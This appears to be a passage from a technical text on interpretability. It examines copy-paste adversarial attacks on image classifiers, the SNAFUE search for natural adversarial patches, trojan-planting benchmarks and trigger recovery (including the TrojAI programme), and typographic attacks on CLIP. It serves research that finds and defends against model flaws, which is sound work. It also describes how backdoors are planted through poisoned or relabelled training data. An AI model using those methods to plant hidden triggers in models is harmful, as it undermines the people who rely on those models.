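The number of attacks is also small. In their 2023 paper, Casper and colleagues count nine earlier successful copy-paste attacks on ImageNet networks, three each from Carter's group, Hernandez's group and their own. Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell have since replicated all nine with an automatic search. Nobody knows how many readings of a network led to photographs that didn't work. If a method suggests one photograph that works for every twenty that don't, it may still help find flaws, but each new suggestion deserves very little trust until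 someone tests it.

### What a success shows

A successful paste shows that the inserted photograph changed how the network classified that picture, because nothing else is different. If someone predicted the target class beforehand, the result also shows that their reading of the network was at least partly correct, because a lucky guess among 1,000 classes is unlikely.

That last argument is weaker when the two classes are similar. Casper and colleagues note in the 2023 paper that copy-paste attacks tend to be much easier between related classes, and most of the best-known examples are of this type. For many bee pictures, "fly" may already be the second most likely answer, so anything that makes the bee harder to recognise could move "fly" into first place.

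Suppose a picture has a score of 4 for "bee", 3 for "fly" and negligible scores for the other classes. The network then gives "fly" a probability of 27%. If a pasted photograph covers the bee's striped body, so that the bee score falls to 0 and the fly score stays at 3, the probability of "fly" rises to 95% without any additional evidence of a fly. An unrelated object, such as a teapot, could have the same effect. To rule this out, one should record the target's score $z_t$ as well as its probability. If $z_t$ doesn't rise, the photograph has worked by lowering the bee score.

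A successful paste also doesn't show which property of the photograph mattered, so the test with coloured discs and a grey traffic light would still be needed. It doesn't show that the network relies on the same association in ordinary use either. ImageNet may contain very few pictures of a bee next to a traffic light. If so, the error would almost never occur there and might be unrelated to how the network recognises most flies.

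### What pasting does by itself

Pasted objects can also cause errors when no theory guided the choice of object. Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, tested object detectors, which draw a box around each object in a picture and label it. They cut an elephant out of one photograph and moved it around a picture of a living room. In some positions the detector missed the elephant or called it a chair. It also missed a cup and some books elsewhere in the room, and labeled a chair as a couch.

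They then measured the effect on 29 pictures, moving an object across each one in steps of five pixels. They matched the boxes for the original objects before and after the paste and counted a position as affected if the average overlap fell below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, which is a lenient standard, the table gives these results:

| Positions included | Share affected |
|---|---|
| All positions | 20.6% |
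| Pasted object covers at most 20% of any original object | 6.7% |
| Pasted object covers no original object | 4.5% |

Much of the damage therefore comes from covering something up, but an object that touches nothing can also change what the detector finds elsewhere. With a threshold of 0.99, which requires an almost perfect match, the share in the last row rose to 22.4%, although many of those changes must be slight shifts of a box.

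Rosenfeld and colleagues discuss several possible reasons for the errors. A cut-out has abrupt edges that photographs seldom contain. Pasting it may also create a scene unlike anything in the training data, such as an elephant with books. But unfamiliar combinations can't be the whole explanation, because errors also appeared when they copied an object to another place in the same picture. In one of these pictures, a detector labeled the foot of a cow near a television as a remote control.

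They suspect that most of the errors have a common cause, which they call feature interference. The detector computes its label from the activations in a rectangular region, but those activations also depend on pixels outside the region. One detector labelled a partly hidden cat as a zebra. The label stayed the same when they blacked out everything outside the cat's box, but it changed to "cat" when they also blacked out the pixels inside the box that didn't belong to the cat. When they then put random noise outside the box, the label changed to "dog".

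Not all of this applies to classifiers. Detectors usually have a step that discards overlapping boxes, so losing one box can bring back another. Ordinary classifiers have no such step, but they have to give a single answer for the whole picture, so interference between objects may be at least as serious. Occlusion, hard edges and strange scenes can affect them too. So when a label changes after a paste, the first check is how often pasting some other object would also have changed it.

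### Controls for a pasted photograph

The natural comparison is with other pastes of the same size, in the same position, on the same source pictures. Size matters because changing only the size of the pasted baseball changed the label from "great white shark" to "baseball". Position matters because covering the bee's wings removes different evidence than covering the leaf behind it. Placing some pastes where they don't touch the bee would also help.

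| Control | What it keeps from the traffic light | If it works as well as the traffic light |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Area and position | Covering part of the picture is enough |
| Photographs of unrelated objects | Area, position, hard edges and an unexpected object | Almost any object will do |
| Blurred blob in matching colours | Area, position and rough colours | The colours are enough |
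| The same photograph cut into small tiles and shuffled | Exact colours and most of the fine texture | The arrangement of the lights doesn't matter |

Carter and colleagues used the first of these. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues don't report pasting unrelated objects or coloured blobs into their bee pictures, so their experiment can't show whether the effect came from the traffic light or just from a patch of red, amber and green. For the elephants, a plain blue rectangle would be the obvious control.

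Let $\overline{\Delta z_t}$ be the average change in the target's score over all the source pictures, including those where the attack fails. The effect of the named object is then

$$\text{effect} = \overline{\Delta z_t}(\text{named object}) - \overline{\Delta z_t}(\text{controls})$$

One photograph of the object isn't enough, since its particular lighting or texture could cause the effect, rather than the kind of object it shows. Photographs of several traffic lights, with different backgrounds and angles, should all produce the effect at least to some degree.

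An experimenter who tries ten traffic lights and keeps the best should compare it with the best of ten unrelated photographs. If there are ten traffic lights and 90 unrelated objects, and traffic lights work no better than the others, the most effective of the hundred photographs will still be a traffic light one time in ten. A simple way to avoid the problem is to choose the photograph using one half of the bee pictures and report its success rate on the other half.

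Testing 100 photographs on 50 source pictures takes 5,000 runs of the classifier, about two and a half times the number of patched pictures in one of the short patch searches described earlier.

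## Automatic search for natural patches

People found each of the nine known copy-paste attacks on ImageNet networks by studying some interpretation of the network and thinking of an object to paste. That takes time, and people are likely to overlook features that don't resemble anything familiar. Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell automated the search with a program called SNAFUE (Search for Natural Adversarial Features Using Embeddings). An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a picture. SNAFUE uses the attacked network's activations as embeddings and looks for photographs whose activations resemble those of patches made with BigGAN.

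### From synthetic patches to photographs

The attacked network was a ResNet18, a smaller relative of the ResNet50, and the embeddings came from its next-to-last layer. For each pair of source and target classes, the program works as follows:

1. It optimizes 30 patches in BigGAN to make the network give source-class pictures the target label, and keeps the 10 most effective.
2. It compares the embeddings of these 10 patches with those of 265,457 candidate photographs.
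3. It discards any photograph for which the target class is among the network's ten most likely labels.
4. It takes the 300 remaining photographs that are most similar to any of the synthetic patches.
5. It pastes each of the 300 at random places into 50 source-class pictures from ImageNet's validation set, and keeps the 10 that raise the target confidence most.

Most of the computing time goes into making the synthetic patches. Making 30 patches requires gradients for 61,440 patched pictures, or 2,048 per patch. The screening adds 15,000 pictures without gradients. Pasting every candidate into the 50 source pictures would produce more than 13 million pictures to process. SNAFUE avoids this by embedding each photograph once, on its own, and reusing the embedding for every pair of classes.

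The candidates don't need labels. They came from ImageNet's validation set, a reduced version of ImageNet, a catalogue of surfaces such as wood and fabric, and a mixed collection used in interpretability research, plus four images for a test with planted triggers. The source counts Casper and colleagues list add up to 245,457, exactly 20,000 fewer than their stated total, so one figure is probably a misprint.

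Similar activations are a reasonable guide, since the last layer computes its scores from them. But the program embeds each patch alone, while the attack places it in a scene, so the search could find unsuitable photographs. For example, the embedding of the patch that looked like a crane but worked as a pufferfish would probably lead to photographs of cranes. These may not have a pufferfish's colouring, and the screening would then have to reject them.

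### How SNAFUE weights the features

Ten patches optimized for the same error may have only some features in common. SNAFUE gives less weight to features whose activation varies a lot from patch to patch:

$$w_j = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{s_j}{\mu_j}\right)$$

Here $\mu_j$ is the mean activation of feature $j$ over the synthetic patches and $s_j$ is its standard deviation. Their ratio is the coefficient of variation. (The original formula adds a tiny constant to $\mu_j$ to avoid dividing by zero.)

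Suppose there are three patches and two features. The first feature has activations of 4, 5 and 6. Its mean is 5 and its standard deviation is 1, so the coefficient of variation is 0.2 and the weight is 0.8. The second feature has activations of 0, 0 and 9. Its mean is 3 and its standard deviation is about 5.2, so the coefficient is above 1 and the weight is 0.

The program multiplies the patches' activations by these weights and measures how well a weighted patch $v$ matches a photograph $u$ by cosine similarity:

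$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

A useful side effect of leaving the photographs' activations unweighted is that the search favors photographs that show the common feature and little else. In the example, every weighted patch has a positive value for the first feature and 0 for the second, so a photograph with activations of (4, 0) gets a similarity of 1, and one with (4, 3) gets 0.8.

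The rule gives little weight to features that appear in only some of the patches. With ten patches, a feature that is equally active in six and zero in the other four gets a weight of 0.14. If it is active in only five, it gets 0. If half the patches fooled the network with stripes and half with circles, the program could therefore ignore both. Activations in this layer are rarely exactly zero, so the loss is probably less severe in practice, but the weights still favour a single common theme.

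A further set of weights is meant to give the more effective patches more influence:

$$h_i = \frac{g_i - g_{\text{low}}}{g_{\text{high}} - g_{\text{low}}}$$

Here $g_i$ is the average increase in target confidence from patch $i$, and $g_{\text{low}}$ and $g_{\text{high}}$ are the smallest and largest of these gains. Gains of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 would give weights of 0, 0.5 and 1. As the formulas are written, the weights only remove the weakest patch, whose weight is 0. Each weight multiplies a patch's whole embedding by a single number, and cosine similarity depends only on an embedding's direction, so halving all the activations leaves the similarity unchanged. Unless the program applies the weights in some way the formulas don't describe, a barely effective patch influences the search as much as the best one.

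### Similar classes

The team first tried SNAFUE on the nine earlier attacks. SNAFUE found photographs that worked for all nine. In most cases, the photographs showed features similar to those people had found, along with some that nobody had reported. The test was easy in one respect, because people already knew that a suitable photograph existed for each attack.

A much larger search covered 5,000 pairs of similar classes. For each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the team targeted the five other classes that the ResNet18 rated most probable, on average, for pictures of that class. They defined a patch's success rate as the share of pictures that got the target label with the patch minus the share that got it without. If the network labels 5 of 50 bee pictures as flies before pasting and 30 afterwards, the success rate is 50%.

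| Photographs | Number | Success rate of at least 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Ten for each of 5,000 similar pairs | 50,000 | 3,451 (6.9%) |
| Only the best one for each similar pair | 5,000 | 963 (19.3%) |
| Crops from pictures of the target class | not stated | 10.4% |
| Ten for each of 100 pairs of clothing and traffic classes | 1,000 | 1 (0.1%) |

(The paper prints 19.5% for the second row, but 963 out of 5,000 is 19.3%.)

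All of the 3,451 successful photographs must belong to the 963 pairs whose best photograph succeeded, an average of 3.6 out of 10 per pair. This is what one would expect if the photographs for a pair shared a feature that the network associates with the target class. For example, several cats made it label photocopiers as printers. But the same clustering would appear if the network's classifications for some pairs were so uncertain that almost any pasted object could change them.

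Casper and colleagues also report that for all but one of the 5,000 pairs, at least one photograph caused the intended error in at least one source picture. This test was lenient because each pair needed only one error across ten selected photographs and 50 source pictures, and the network already tended to confuse the paired classes.

The patches were also large. The program pasted them at 100 by 100 pixels into images of 256 by 256, so each covered about 15% of the image, compared with about 6% in Casper, Nadeau and colleagues' study of BigGAN patches. A larger patch can show more of the pasted object but also hides more of the original one, so the success rates in the two studies are not directly comparable.

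The final scores may also be too high. The paper mentions no separate pictures for measuring them, so the team apparently tested the ten photographs on the same 50 source pictures the program had used to choose them. A photograph that really works 40% of the time would reach 50% on a random set of 50 pictures about one time in ten, so picking the best 10 of 300 will tend to favor photographs that scored well partly by chance.

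### What the target-class control shows

The 10.4% in the table comes from a control in which the team cut patches from the center of target-class images and kept the best ones, in the same proportion as SNAFUE does. In the bee and fly example, this would mean pasting pieces of fly photographs into pictures of bees.

In the control, nine out of ten selected pieces of the actual target failed to reach a 50% success rate, which is a demanding standard when the original object is still in the picture. SNAFUE's photographs met it 6.9% of the time, about two thirds as often as the pieces of the target, even though the program had discarded everything the network tended to label as the target.

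The ordering is reassuring too. BigGAN patches had far more effect than photographs of the target class, which raised the suspicion that they contained something no photograph has. SNAFUE's photographs had less effect than the target itself, as one would expect of ordinary objects that share some of its features. (The control did much better than the target-class photographs in the earlier study, but those were smaller, nobody had selected them for their effect, and the target classes were random.)

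However, the control doesn't test whether the search helped. Testing that would require taking 300 random photographs from the same collection, applying the same filter and keeping the 10 that work best on the source pictures. If 6% of those also reached a success rate of 50%, the synthetic patches and embeddings would have contributed very little, and most of the successes would come from covering part of the picture and trying many photographs.

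One of the team's own experiments makes this possibility harder to dismiss. On 100 random pairs of classes, they varied how many synthetic patches SNAFUE made and how many photographs it screened. Screening more photographs improved the results, but anything from 4 to 64 synthetic patches worked about equally well. The team's explanation is that synthetic patches for the same error tend to be similar, so extra ones add little. That is plausible, but the results would look much the same if the final screening accounted for most of the method's success. However, Casper and colleagues mention in the 2023 paper that embeddings from this layer worked better than others they tried, so the similarity search must contribute something.

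### From clothing to traffic

To test dissimilar classes, the team paired ten kinds of clothing, such as jerseys and trench coats, with ten traffic-related classes, such as fire engines and street signs. They were concerned that an unusual combination of objects might cause a car's vision system to miss a pedestrian. They used clothing to represent pedestrians because ImageNet has no pedestrian class.

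The synthetic patches usually fooled the network on more than half of the source pictures, but only 1 of the 1,000 photographs did so on at least half. Just over half of the photographs (54%) fooled it on at least one picture, and 87 of the 100 pairs had at least one such photograph.

Casper and colleagues say this may be a limitation of SNAFUE or of copy-paste attacks in general. Either way, the gap between synthetic patches and photographs is informative. If a BigGAN patch makes the network label a jersey as a fire engine, and the photographs with the most similar activations don't, much of the patch's effect probably comes from something those photographs lack, perhaps a fine texture or an exaggerated mixture of features that no real object has. Someone who named the object in such a patch and concluded that the network associates it with fire engines would probably be wrong, at least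 if they expected photographs of that object to have the same effect.

The result is mildly encouraging for cars, but it comes from a small classifier and a set of photographs that may not include the dangerous object.

### Failures and ambiguous results

SNAFUE can only return images in its collection, and Casper and colleagues list a missing object as one of five failure modes. The search can also miss images that are in the collection. When the team added four images that they had trained a network to respond to, only two appeared among the top ten for their attacks. An unsuccessful search is therefore weak evidence that a network has no such flaw.

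Other failures concern the photographs that SNAFUE returns. Some resemble the target class, like the African elephants that made the network label a hippopotamus as an Indian elephant. The filter misses these because it relies on the attacked network's labels. It could also miss a picture of the target class itself if the network fails to recognise it. Sometimes the photographs have no visible theme. For example, the set that made the network label damselflies as dragonflies was too varied to suggest any simple explanation.

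The most instructive failure occurs when the photographs have too much in common. With the redbone and the vizsla, the brown animals, the green grass, or another shared feature might have caused the error. More photographs of the same kind wouldn't show which. That would require pictures that separate the features, such as a brown dog indoors and a lawn without a dog. SNAFUE produces a short list of candidates for such an experiment but doesn't carry it out.

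The team also tried to automate the description of the photographs. A captioning model, BLIP, described each of the ten photographs in a set, and ChatGPT (version 3.5) then summarized what the ten captions had in common. They tried this on five sets:

| Feature, as people described it | Error it caused | Automatic summary |
|---|---|---|
| Cats | Envelope → carton | Cats |
| Young children | Tandem bicycle → tricycle | Children and babies |
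| Black and white birds | Label changed to "killer whale" | Birds |
| Parallel lines | Label changed to "spatula" | No clear common theme |
| Red or orange cars | Label changed to "fiddler crab" | Vehicles, mainly cars |

The summaries worked when the feature was a kind of object and failed when it was a colour or pattern. "Birds" correctly describes the pictures but doesn't explain why the network's output was "killer whale". ChatGPT received only BLIP's captions, so it couldn't recover colours the captions left out. The trial is therefore weak evidence about newer models that can process all ten photographs at once. Such a model could still pick out the feature most obvious to a person, which may not be the one the attacked network responds to.

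### Later searches

The closest successor that retrieves real photographs is DASH, by Augustin and colleagues. It searches for pictures that make a vision-language model report an object that isn't there. For each object, DASH starts with 50 images optimized in a diffusion model and retrieves the 20 photographs most similar to each image from ReLAION-5B, a collection of billions of web images. When a photograph causes the error, DASH retrieves 50 more like it, excluding near-duplicates, and checks whether they also cause the error. This second round tests whether the error extends to new pictures, which SNAFUE's reported scores don't show.

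DASH also compares its method with a simpler version, which SNAFUE does not do. In the simpler version, a language model without access to the attacked model writes 50 descriptions of scenes that might cause the error, and the program searches for photographs that match them. For a model called PaliGemma, this produced about 99,000 photographs in 1,892 groups. Starting from the same descriptions but optimizing images against PaliGemma produced about 222,000 photographs in 3,895 groups. Optimization therefore roughly doubled the results, though the simpler version still found many photographs.

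When the object was a dam, DASH's text search on another model led to waterfalls and other water, while its optimized images also led to stranger matches, such as cartoon frogs, bare feet and a park bench. People checked ten photographs for each of 380 objects and found that 5.2% did contain the object and 7.8% were ambiguous, so the remaining 87% were real errors. Because DASH uses whole photographs, hard edges and hidden objects can't explain its results. But a whole photograph contains many features, and the method doesn't isolate the one that causes the error.

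Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, start from neurons instead of patches. CLIP is a network that learned to give pictures and their captions similar embeddings. It can classify a picture by comparing the picture's embedding with the embeddings of class names. For each neuron, the team estimated the direction in which it moves the picture's embedding, and approximated that direction by a weighted sum of word embeddings:

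$$r_n \approx \sum_j \gamma_{j,n}\, t_j$$

Here $r_n$ is the direction for neuron $n$, $t_j$ is the embedding of word $j$, and nearly all of the weights $\gamma_{j,n}$ are zero. One neuron's list included both "yacht" and "cabriolet". To find words that might make CLIP confuse two classes, the program adds up each word's weights across the 100 neurons that contribute most to telling the classes apart, with more influential neurons counting more. A language model then writes scene descriptions that combine the highest-scoring words with the correct class, and an image generator draws the scenes.

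The team tested five pairs of classes, and for each picture CLIP had to choose between the two class names. It misclassified an average of 5 to 23 out of 100 pictures, compared with at most 1.3 when the words came from 100 random neurons. This control shows that the choice of neurons matters, and SNAFUE needs a similar test with random photographs. A simpler baseline, which used the words whose embeddings best matched the difference between the two class names, did worse on all five pairs, though only slightly for birds mistaken for frogs (5.0 against 8.0, with a lot of variation between runs). All the pictures were generated, so testing pasted or retrieved photographs would be a useful further check.

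Sparse autoencoders could help make SNAFUE's results less ambiguous. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a network's activations as a list of numbers that are nearly all zero, in the hope that each nonzero number represents one recognisable feature. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies this to CLIP and to DINOv2, another image network. A user can select part of a picture and retrieve other images that share its features. If SNAFUE compared patches and photographs this way, it could report which features they share instead of just a similarity score.

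Even then, the reported feature might not be enough to cause the error. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes an experiment on a network that identifies types of aircraft. Blurring the parts of a picture associated with selected features weakened the network's evidence for its answer more than blurring random parts did. But suppressing the same features inside the network had a much smaller effect and never changed its answer. The features marked parts of the picture that mattered to the answer, but the network's evidence was evidently spread over many other features too.

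Other recent methods search directly over descriptions. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (Song, Go and Jung, 2026) uses a language model to propose changes to a picture's background, weather, materials or colours, and an image editor to make them. The search needs only the attacked model's outputs, not its weights. It learns from successful and failed proposals, and combines only changes that strengthen the attack. Some of the resulting instructions also worked on other pictures of the same class. Each attack comes with a description in words, though the editor may change more than the description mentions.

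*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes a system that goes further towards replacing the person who interprets the results. It proposes an attribute that a vision model may rely on, tests this with experiments, and starts again if its explanation doesn't match the model's behaviour. For the redbone, such a system could in principle test the grass and the brown fur separately. To check the system's explanations, the researchers built 130 models with known dependencies on particular attributes, but the true dependencies are not known for the 5,000 pairs of classes that SNAFUE searched.

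## Tests with planted associations

If SNAFUE's results suggest that cats make a network label photocopiers as printers, researchers can test this by pasting more cats into photos of photocopiers. But they can't measure how much SNAFUE missed, because no one has a full list of an ordinary network's associations. Researchers can get a known list by planting associations themselves. A planted association is called a trojan, and the feature that activates it is called a trigger. A person then looks at a tool's images and tries to name the trigger, and the researchers can score the answer because they chose the trigger.

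Casper and colleagues built their 2023 benchmark around planted associations. They compare finding one to finding a flaw that a test set misses. A tool that explains a network's behaviour on a fixed set of pictures can't reveal a trigger that appears in none of them.

### Twelve trojans in one network

The team took a ResNet50 already trained to classify ImageNet pictures, altered a small share of the training data and trained the network for two more passes over the data. Its accuracy on unaltered pictures fell by 2.9 percentage points. They chose the classes at random, so most triggers are unrelated to their targets. The success rate measures how well each trojan worked on validation pictures.

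| Trigger | Type | Source → target | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiley emoji | Patch | Any → bullfrog | 95.8% |
| Clownfish | Patch | Any → albatross | 93.3% |
| Green star | Patch | Wallet → orangutan | 98.0% |
| Strawberry | Patch | Red wolf → goose | 92.0% |
| Jaguar | Style | Any → vizsla | 98.1% |
| Elephant skin | Style | Any → ice cream | 100% |
| Jellybeans | Style | Piggy bank → ruler | 96.0% |
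| Wood grain | Style | Ladle → capuchin | 82.0% |
| Fork | Natural feature | Any → cicada | 30.8% |
| Apple | Natural feature | Any → bucket | 38.7% |
| Sandwich | Natural feature | Any → cellphone | 37.2% |
| Donut | Natural feature | Any → spoonbill | 42.8% |

For each patch trojan, the team pasted a small picture into one in 3,000 training images and changed those images' labels. They blurred the patch's edges so that the network couldn't just learn to detect a sharp border. For the style trojans, they used a program to redraw the whole image in a texture taken from another image, such as elephant skin.

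The team planted the natural-feature trojans by changing labels, without editing any pictures. For example, they used a detector to find photographs that already contained a fork and relabelled them as "cicada", which affected about one in 1,500 training images. Casper and colleagues think these trojans may be the most realistic of the three types.

Half of the patch and style trojans work on only one source class. For example, the team trained the network to respond to a green star only on wallets by pairing each relabelled picture of a starred wallet with a starred picture of another class that kept its correct label.

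### What a thousand people could recognise

The benchmark compared nine tools. Four were versions of feature visualization, and one was the pixel patch of Brown and colleagues. Another was TABOR, an older method for recovering triggers that also searches over pixels but penalises large patterns. The other three were SNAFUE and the two BigGAN methods (the original attack and the fine-tuned generator).

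Casper and colleagues ran one survey for each of the nine tools and a tenth that showed the images from all of them. Each survey went to 100 people, and nobody took more than one. For every trojan, participants saw ten images and chose which of eight options the images resembled. The team selected the seven wrong options for their similarity to the trigger in colour or meaning. Random guessing would be correct 12.5% of the time.

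The two BigGAN methods and SNAFUE were the best single tools, and one version of feature visualization came close. None helped people succeed more than half the time on average, and none worked for the style trojans. Combining all nine tools gave the best result overall, but the margin could easily be due to chance.

According to MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, the page for a later competition, the record at that point was 49%. Some of those answers must have been lucky guesses. If a share $k$ of answers come from recognising the trigger and the rest are even guesses among eight options, the share of correct answers is

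$$p = k + \frac{1-k}{8}$$

With $p = 0.49$, $k$ is about 0.42. But people don't guess evenly among the options when the images are uninformative. Casper and colleagues suspect that some of TABOR's images, which looked like noise, happened to resemble the right option more than the wrong ones.

The three best tools are the team's own. Casper had helped to devise the original BigGAN attack, and the 2023 paper presents the other two alongside the benchmark. The same people chose the triggers, wrote the options and ran the competing tools. They did tune TABOR for these trojans, but the standard code for visualizing inner neurons sometimes failed and produced only grey images. The ranking is therefore less certain than the finding that people were wrong more than half the time with every tool.

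Visualizing the ten neurons that contributed most to the target class helped people less than visualizing the target class itself. Casper and colleagues suggest that the network detects a trigger through several neurons together, and that many of the ten respond to unrelated features. This is a further drawback of interpreting a network one neuron at a time, as Mu and Andreas did.

Casper and colleagues also tested 16 saliency tools, which mark the parts of a picture that influenced the network's answer. They ran each tool on pictures that contained a patch trigger and measured how well its map matched the patch's position. Most struggled to do better than a simple edge detector. Only occlusion, which covers parts of the picture in turn and records how the output changes, consistently did better. The synthesis tools had a harder task because they had to produce the trigger without being given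 any pictures that contained it.

### The SaTML 2024 competition

The team then invited others to beat the 49% record in a competition at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. Entrants supplied ten images or captions for each of the 12 trojans, and the organisers surveyed 100 people about each entry. They also asked entrants to name four secret natural-feature triggers in the same network, using any method.

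| Entry | Average recognition over 12 trojans | Secret triggers named |
|---|---|---|
| Yun's team, fine-tuned BigGAN | New record, above 49% | 4 of 4 |
| Moore's team, FEUD | About 45% | 3 of 4 |
| Nicolson, TextCAVs | Third place, below FEUD | 4 of 4 |
| Tagade and Rumbelow, Prototype Generation | Fourth place | 3 of 4 |

Only Yun's entry beat the old record. It built on the fine-tuned generator from the 2023 paper, so another group had now succeeded with that approach, though in a contest that the approach's inventors organised.

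FEUD (Feature Embeddings Using Diffusion) begins with a pixel patch optimized to cause the error and penalized for resembling the target class. A captioning program then describes the patch, and a diffusion model redraws it to match the caption.

Moore's employer, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, was also a test team for TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on detecting trojans. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), gives FEUD's score for each trojan. The scores average 59% for the patch trojans, 63% for the natural features and 12.5%, the rate of random guessing, for the styles. Individual scores ranged from 3% for the apple to 92% for the clownfish. With so much variation and only 12 trojans, a gap of a few points between two methods is weak evidence of which would do better on a new set.

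In the competition report, Casper and colleagues judge FEUD's images the most realistic of the four entries. Realism helps when the search has found the trigger, but when the search fails, a diffusion model can still produce a convincing picture of something else. For example, the target for the jaguar style is a breed of dog, and the caption Moore and Shriver published for it describes a dog in the grass with a toy.

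TextCAVs produces words instead of pictures. Nicolson, Gal and Noble (2024), in *TextCAVs*, train a linear map from CLIP's embeddings to the attacked network's activations. The map turns any word, such as "fork", into a direction $v$ among those activations. The network's sensitivity to the word for class $c$ is then

$$S_c = v \cdot \nabla_h z_c$$

where $h$ is the list of activations and $z_c$ the class score. In the next-to-last layer the gradient consists of the class's own weights, so it is the same for every picture, and a user can test a new word at once without collecting any images.

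Prototype Generation optimizes pixels directly, with very few constraints on the image's appearance, and encourages variety among the results. Tagade and Rumbelow found that maximizing the class score alone hid the trojans among the ordinary features of the class. They changed the objective to reduce the problem, but it persisted.

The secret triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Naming them was a harder task than the survey because there were no options to choose from. Two entries named all four, which is very unlikely to be luck and is probably the best evidence that these methods can find an unknown feature. However, Nicolson's automated procedure, like Yun's method, compared the tampered network with a clean one, which isn't possible for an ordinary classifier. It ranked words by how much more sensitive the tampered network was to them. (TextCAVs can also rely on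 a person to pick out the suspicious words.)

A fifth entrant, Hieu Minh Nguyen, used SNAFUE and found only the spoon. He answered boxing gloves for the trojan that targets "punching bag", but the planted trigger was a potted plant. The competition rightly counted this as wrong, though the network may well associate boxing gloves with punching bags. A benchmark that scores only planted triggers can't measure whether a method finds associations the network learned from ImageNet itself.

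### Trigger recovery in the TrojAI programme

TrojAI tested detectors on many more networks, usually to see whether they could tell if a network contained a trojan at all. Its teams settled on two approaches, checking the weights for statistical anomalies and trigger inversion, which searches for an input that sets off the trojan, much as a patch search does. Reese and colleagues call inversion arguably the more successful in the programme's competitive rounds, especially on larger models, though it needs far more computation.

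An inverted trigger can prove that something is wrong with a classifier without showing what it is. Reese and colleagues report that recovered triggers often have no identifiable features, or mix them in an unrecognisable way, which is why Moore's team added a diffusion model. *DISTIL* (2025) uses a diffusion model in the search itself. It starts from pure noise, uses the classifier's gradients to steer each denoising step towards a trigger, and needs no clean images.

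The programme's most relevant finding is that detectors kept raising false alarms on clean networks, some of them caused by what Reese and colleagues call "natural" trojans, shortcuts that the network had learned from untampered data. These alarms are errors for a security team, but they suggest that a search designed for planted triggers can also find unplanted ones. Reese and colleagues say in one place that statistical techniques and patch attacks overcame the problem, but they also list telling natural trojans from planted ones as work still to be done.

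### From planted trojans to ordinary networks

Casper and colleagues acknowledge in the 2023 paper that planting tends to create an unusually strong link between trigger and label, so trojans may be much easier to find than real flaws. The trojans' success rates don't rule this out, even though a less successful trojan was sometimes easier to recognise. The fork trojan worked only 31% of the time, yet 85% of participants recognised the fork in FEUD's images, while 5% recognised the elephant skin, which worked every time. But the fork's success rate may understate the strength of its link, because a fork in a photograph may be small or half hidden, and an optimized patch can show the network a much clearer one. The fork also made the network label nearly a third of pictures as cicadas, which is a stronger effect than most of the clothing and traffic photographs that SNAFUE found had.

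TrojAI has some direct evidence about weak trojans, all from language models. It scores detectors by ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random tampered model as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. On question-answering models whose triggers worked poorly, the detectors' scores typically fell by less than 0.05. In a later round with larger models, four detectors had separated tampered from clean models perfectly, but their scores varied widely on 12 models with less reliable triggers, and the worst fell to about 0.5. Twelve models is a small sample, but the result shows that a perfect score on strong trojans doesn't guarantee success on weaker ones.

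The survey made the task easier in other ways. A blurry image that nobody would call a fork may still look more like a fork than like the other seven options. The researchers also told each tool which target class to attack, and every question involved a trojan. No participant saw images made from a clean network, so the study can't show how often people would see a trigger where none exists. Someone looking for flaws in an ordinary network has to choose among nearly a million pairs of classes without knowing whether any particular pair is affected.

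Casper and colleagues reply that the benchmark is only one way of gaining evidence about a tool. *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* describes finding trojans as "a basic sanity check", since real bugs need not resemble them. This seems a fair way to treat a tool's successes. The team is reluctant to conclude that a tool that can't find a strong trojan is useless for weaker associations. The boxing gloves example suggests they are right, since a tool can miss a planted trigger because it has returned a genuine association.

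Nicolson and colleagues planted an association that is closer to an ordinary shortcut, because it involved no false labels. They wanted a classifier to link atelectasis, a collapsed lung, with medical devices such as tubes and pacemakers, so they trained it on chest X-rays after removing every image that showed atelectasis without such a device. They then used TextCAVs to rank 5,000 sentences from clinical reports by how strongly the classifier associated them with atelectasis. Of the top 50 sentences, 44 mentioned a device.

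For a classifier trained on the full collection, 13 of the top 50 did. Those 13 could reflect a weaker version of the same shortcut, since some patients with collapsed lungs do have tubes. They could equally come from an imperfect translation between CLIP and the classifier, or from noise in the gradients. Nicolson and colleagues couldn't tell which. Comparing the two classifiers made the planted shortcut obvious, but an auditor with only the ordinary classifier couldn't have made that comparison.

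## Pasted words, logos and objects in vision-language models

The classifiers in the earlier experiments learned from photographs that people had sorted into classes. Vision-language models learn mainly from web pictures and the text that accompanies them, and a word handwritten on a sticky note can change the answers of many such models. This association may be less surprising than the one between traffic lights and flies, which have no obvious connection, because the word "iPod" is normally good evidence that there is an iPod nearby.

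### How a written word becomes a visual feature

CLIP, which OpenAI announced in 2021, has one encoder for pictures and another for text, and training makes a picture's embedding more similar to that of its own caption than to those of other captions. To classify a picture $x$, the user writes a short caption for each class $c$ and takes the best match:

$$\hat{c} = \arg\max_c\; \cos\big(E_{\text{image}}(x),\; E_{\text{text}}(\text{"a photo of a } c\text{"})\big)$$

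Nothing in this procedure separates a picture of an object from a picture of its name. In *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022) suspect that networks confuse the two because the text on products, signs and labels so often appears next to the thing it names. If "iPod" is printed on a box and also appears in the caption, recognising the letters helps the image encoder match the picture to the caption, so it learns the letters as a visual feature, much as it learns a wheel or a wing.

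### The apple labelled "iPod"

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied what individual neurons in CLIP respond to. One neuron responded to spiders, to the comic-book hero Spider-Man and to a picture of the word "spider". OpenAI's post about the work, *Multimodal neurons*, describes a "finance" neuron that responded to piggy banks and to a row of dollar signs. The team made CLIP label a dog as a piggy bank by activating that neuron.

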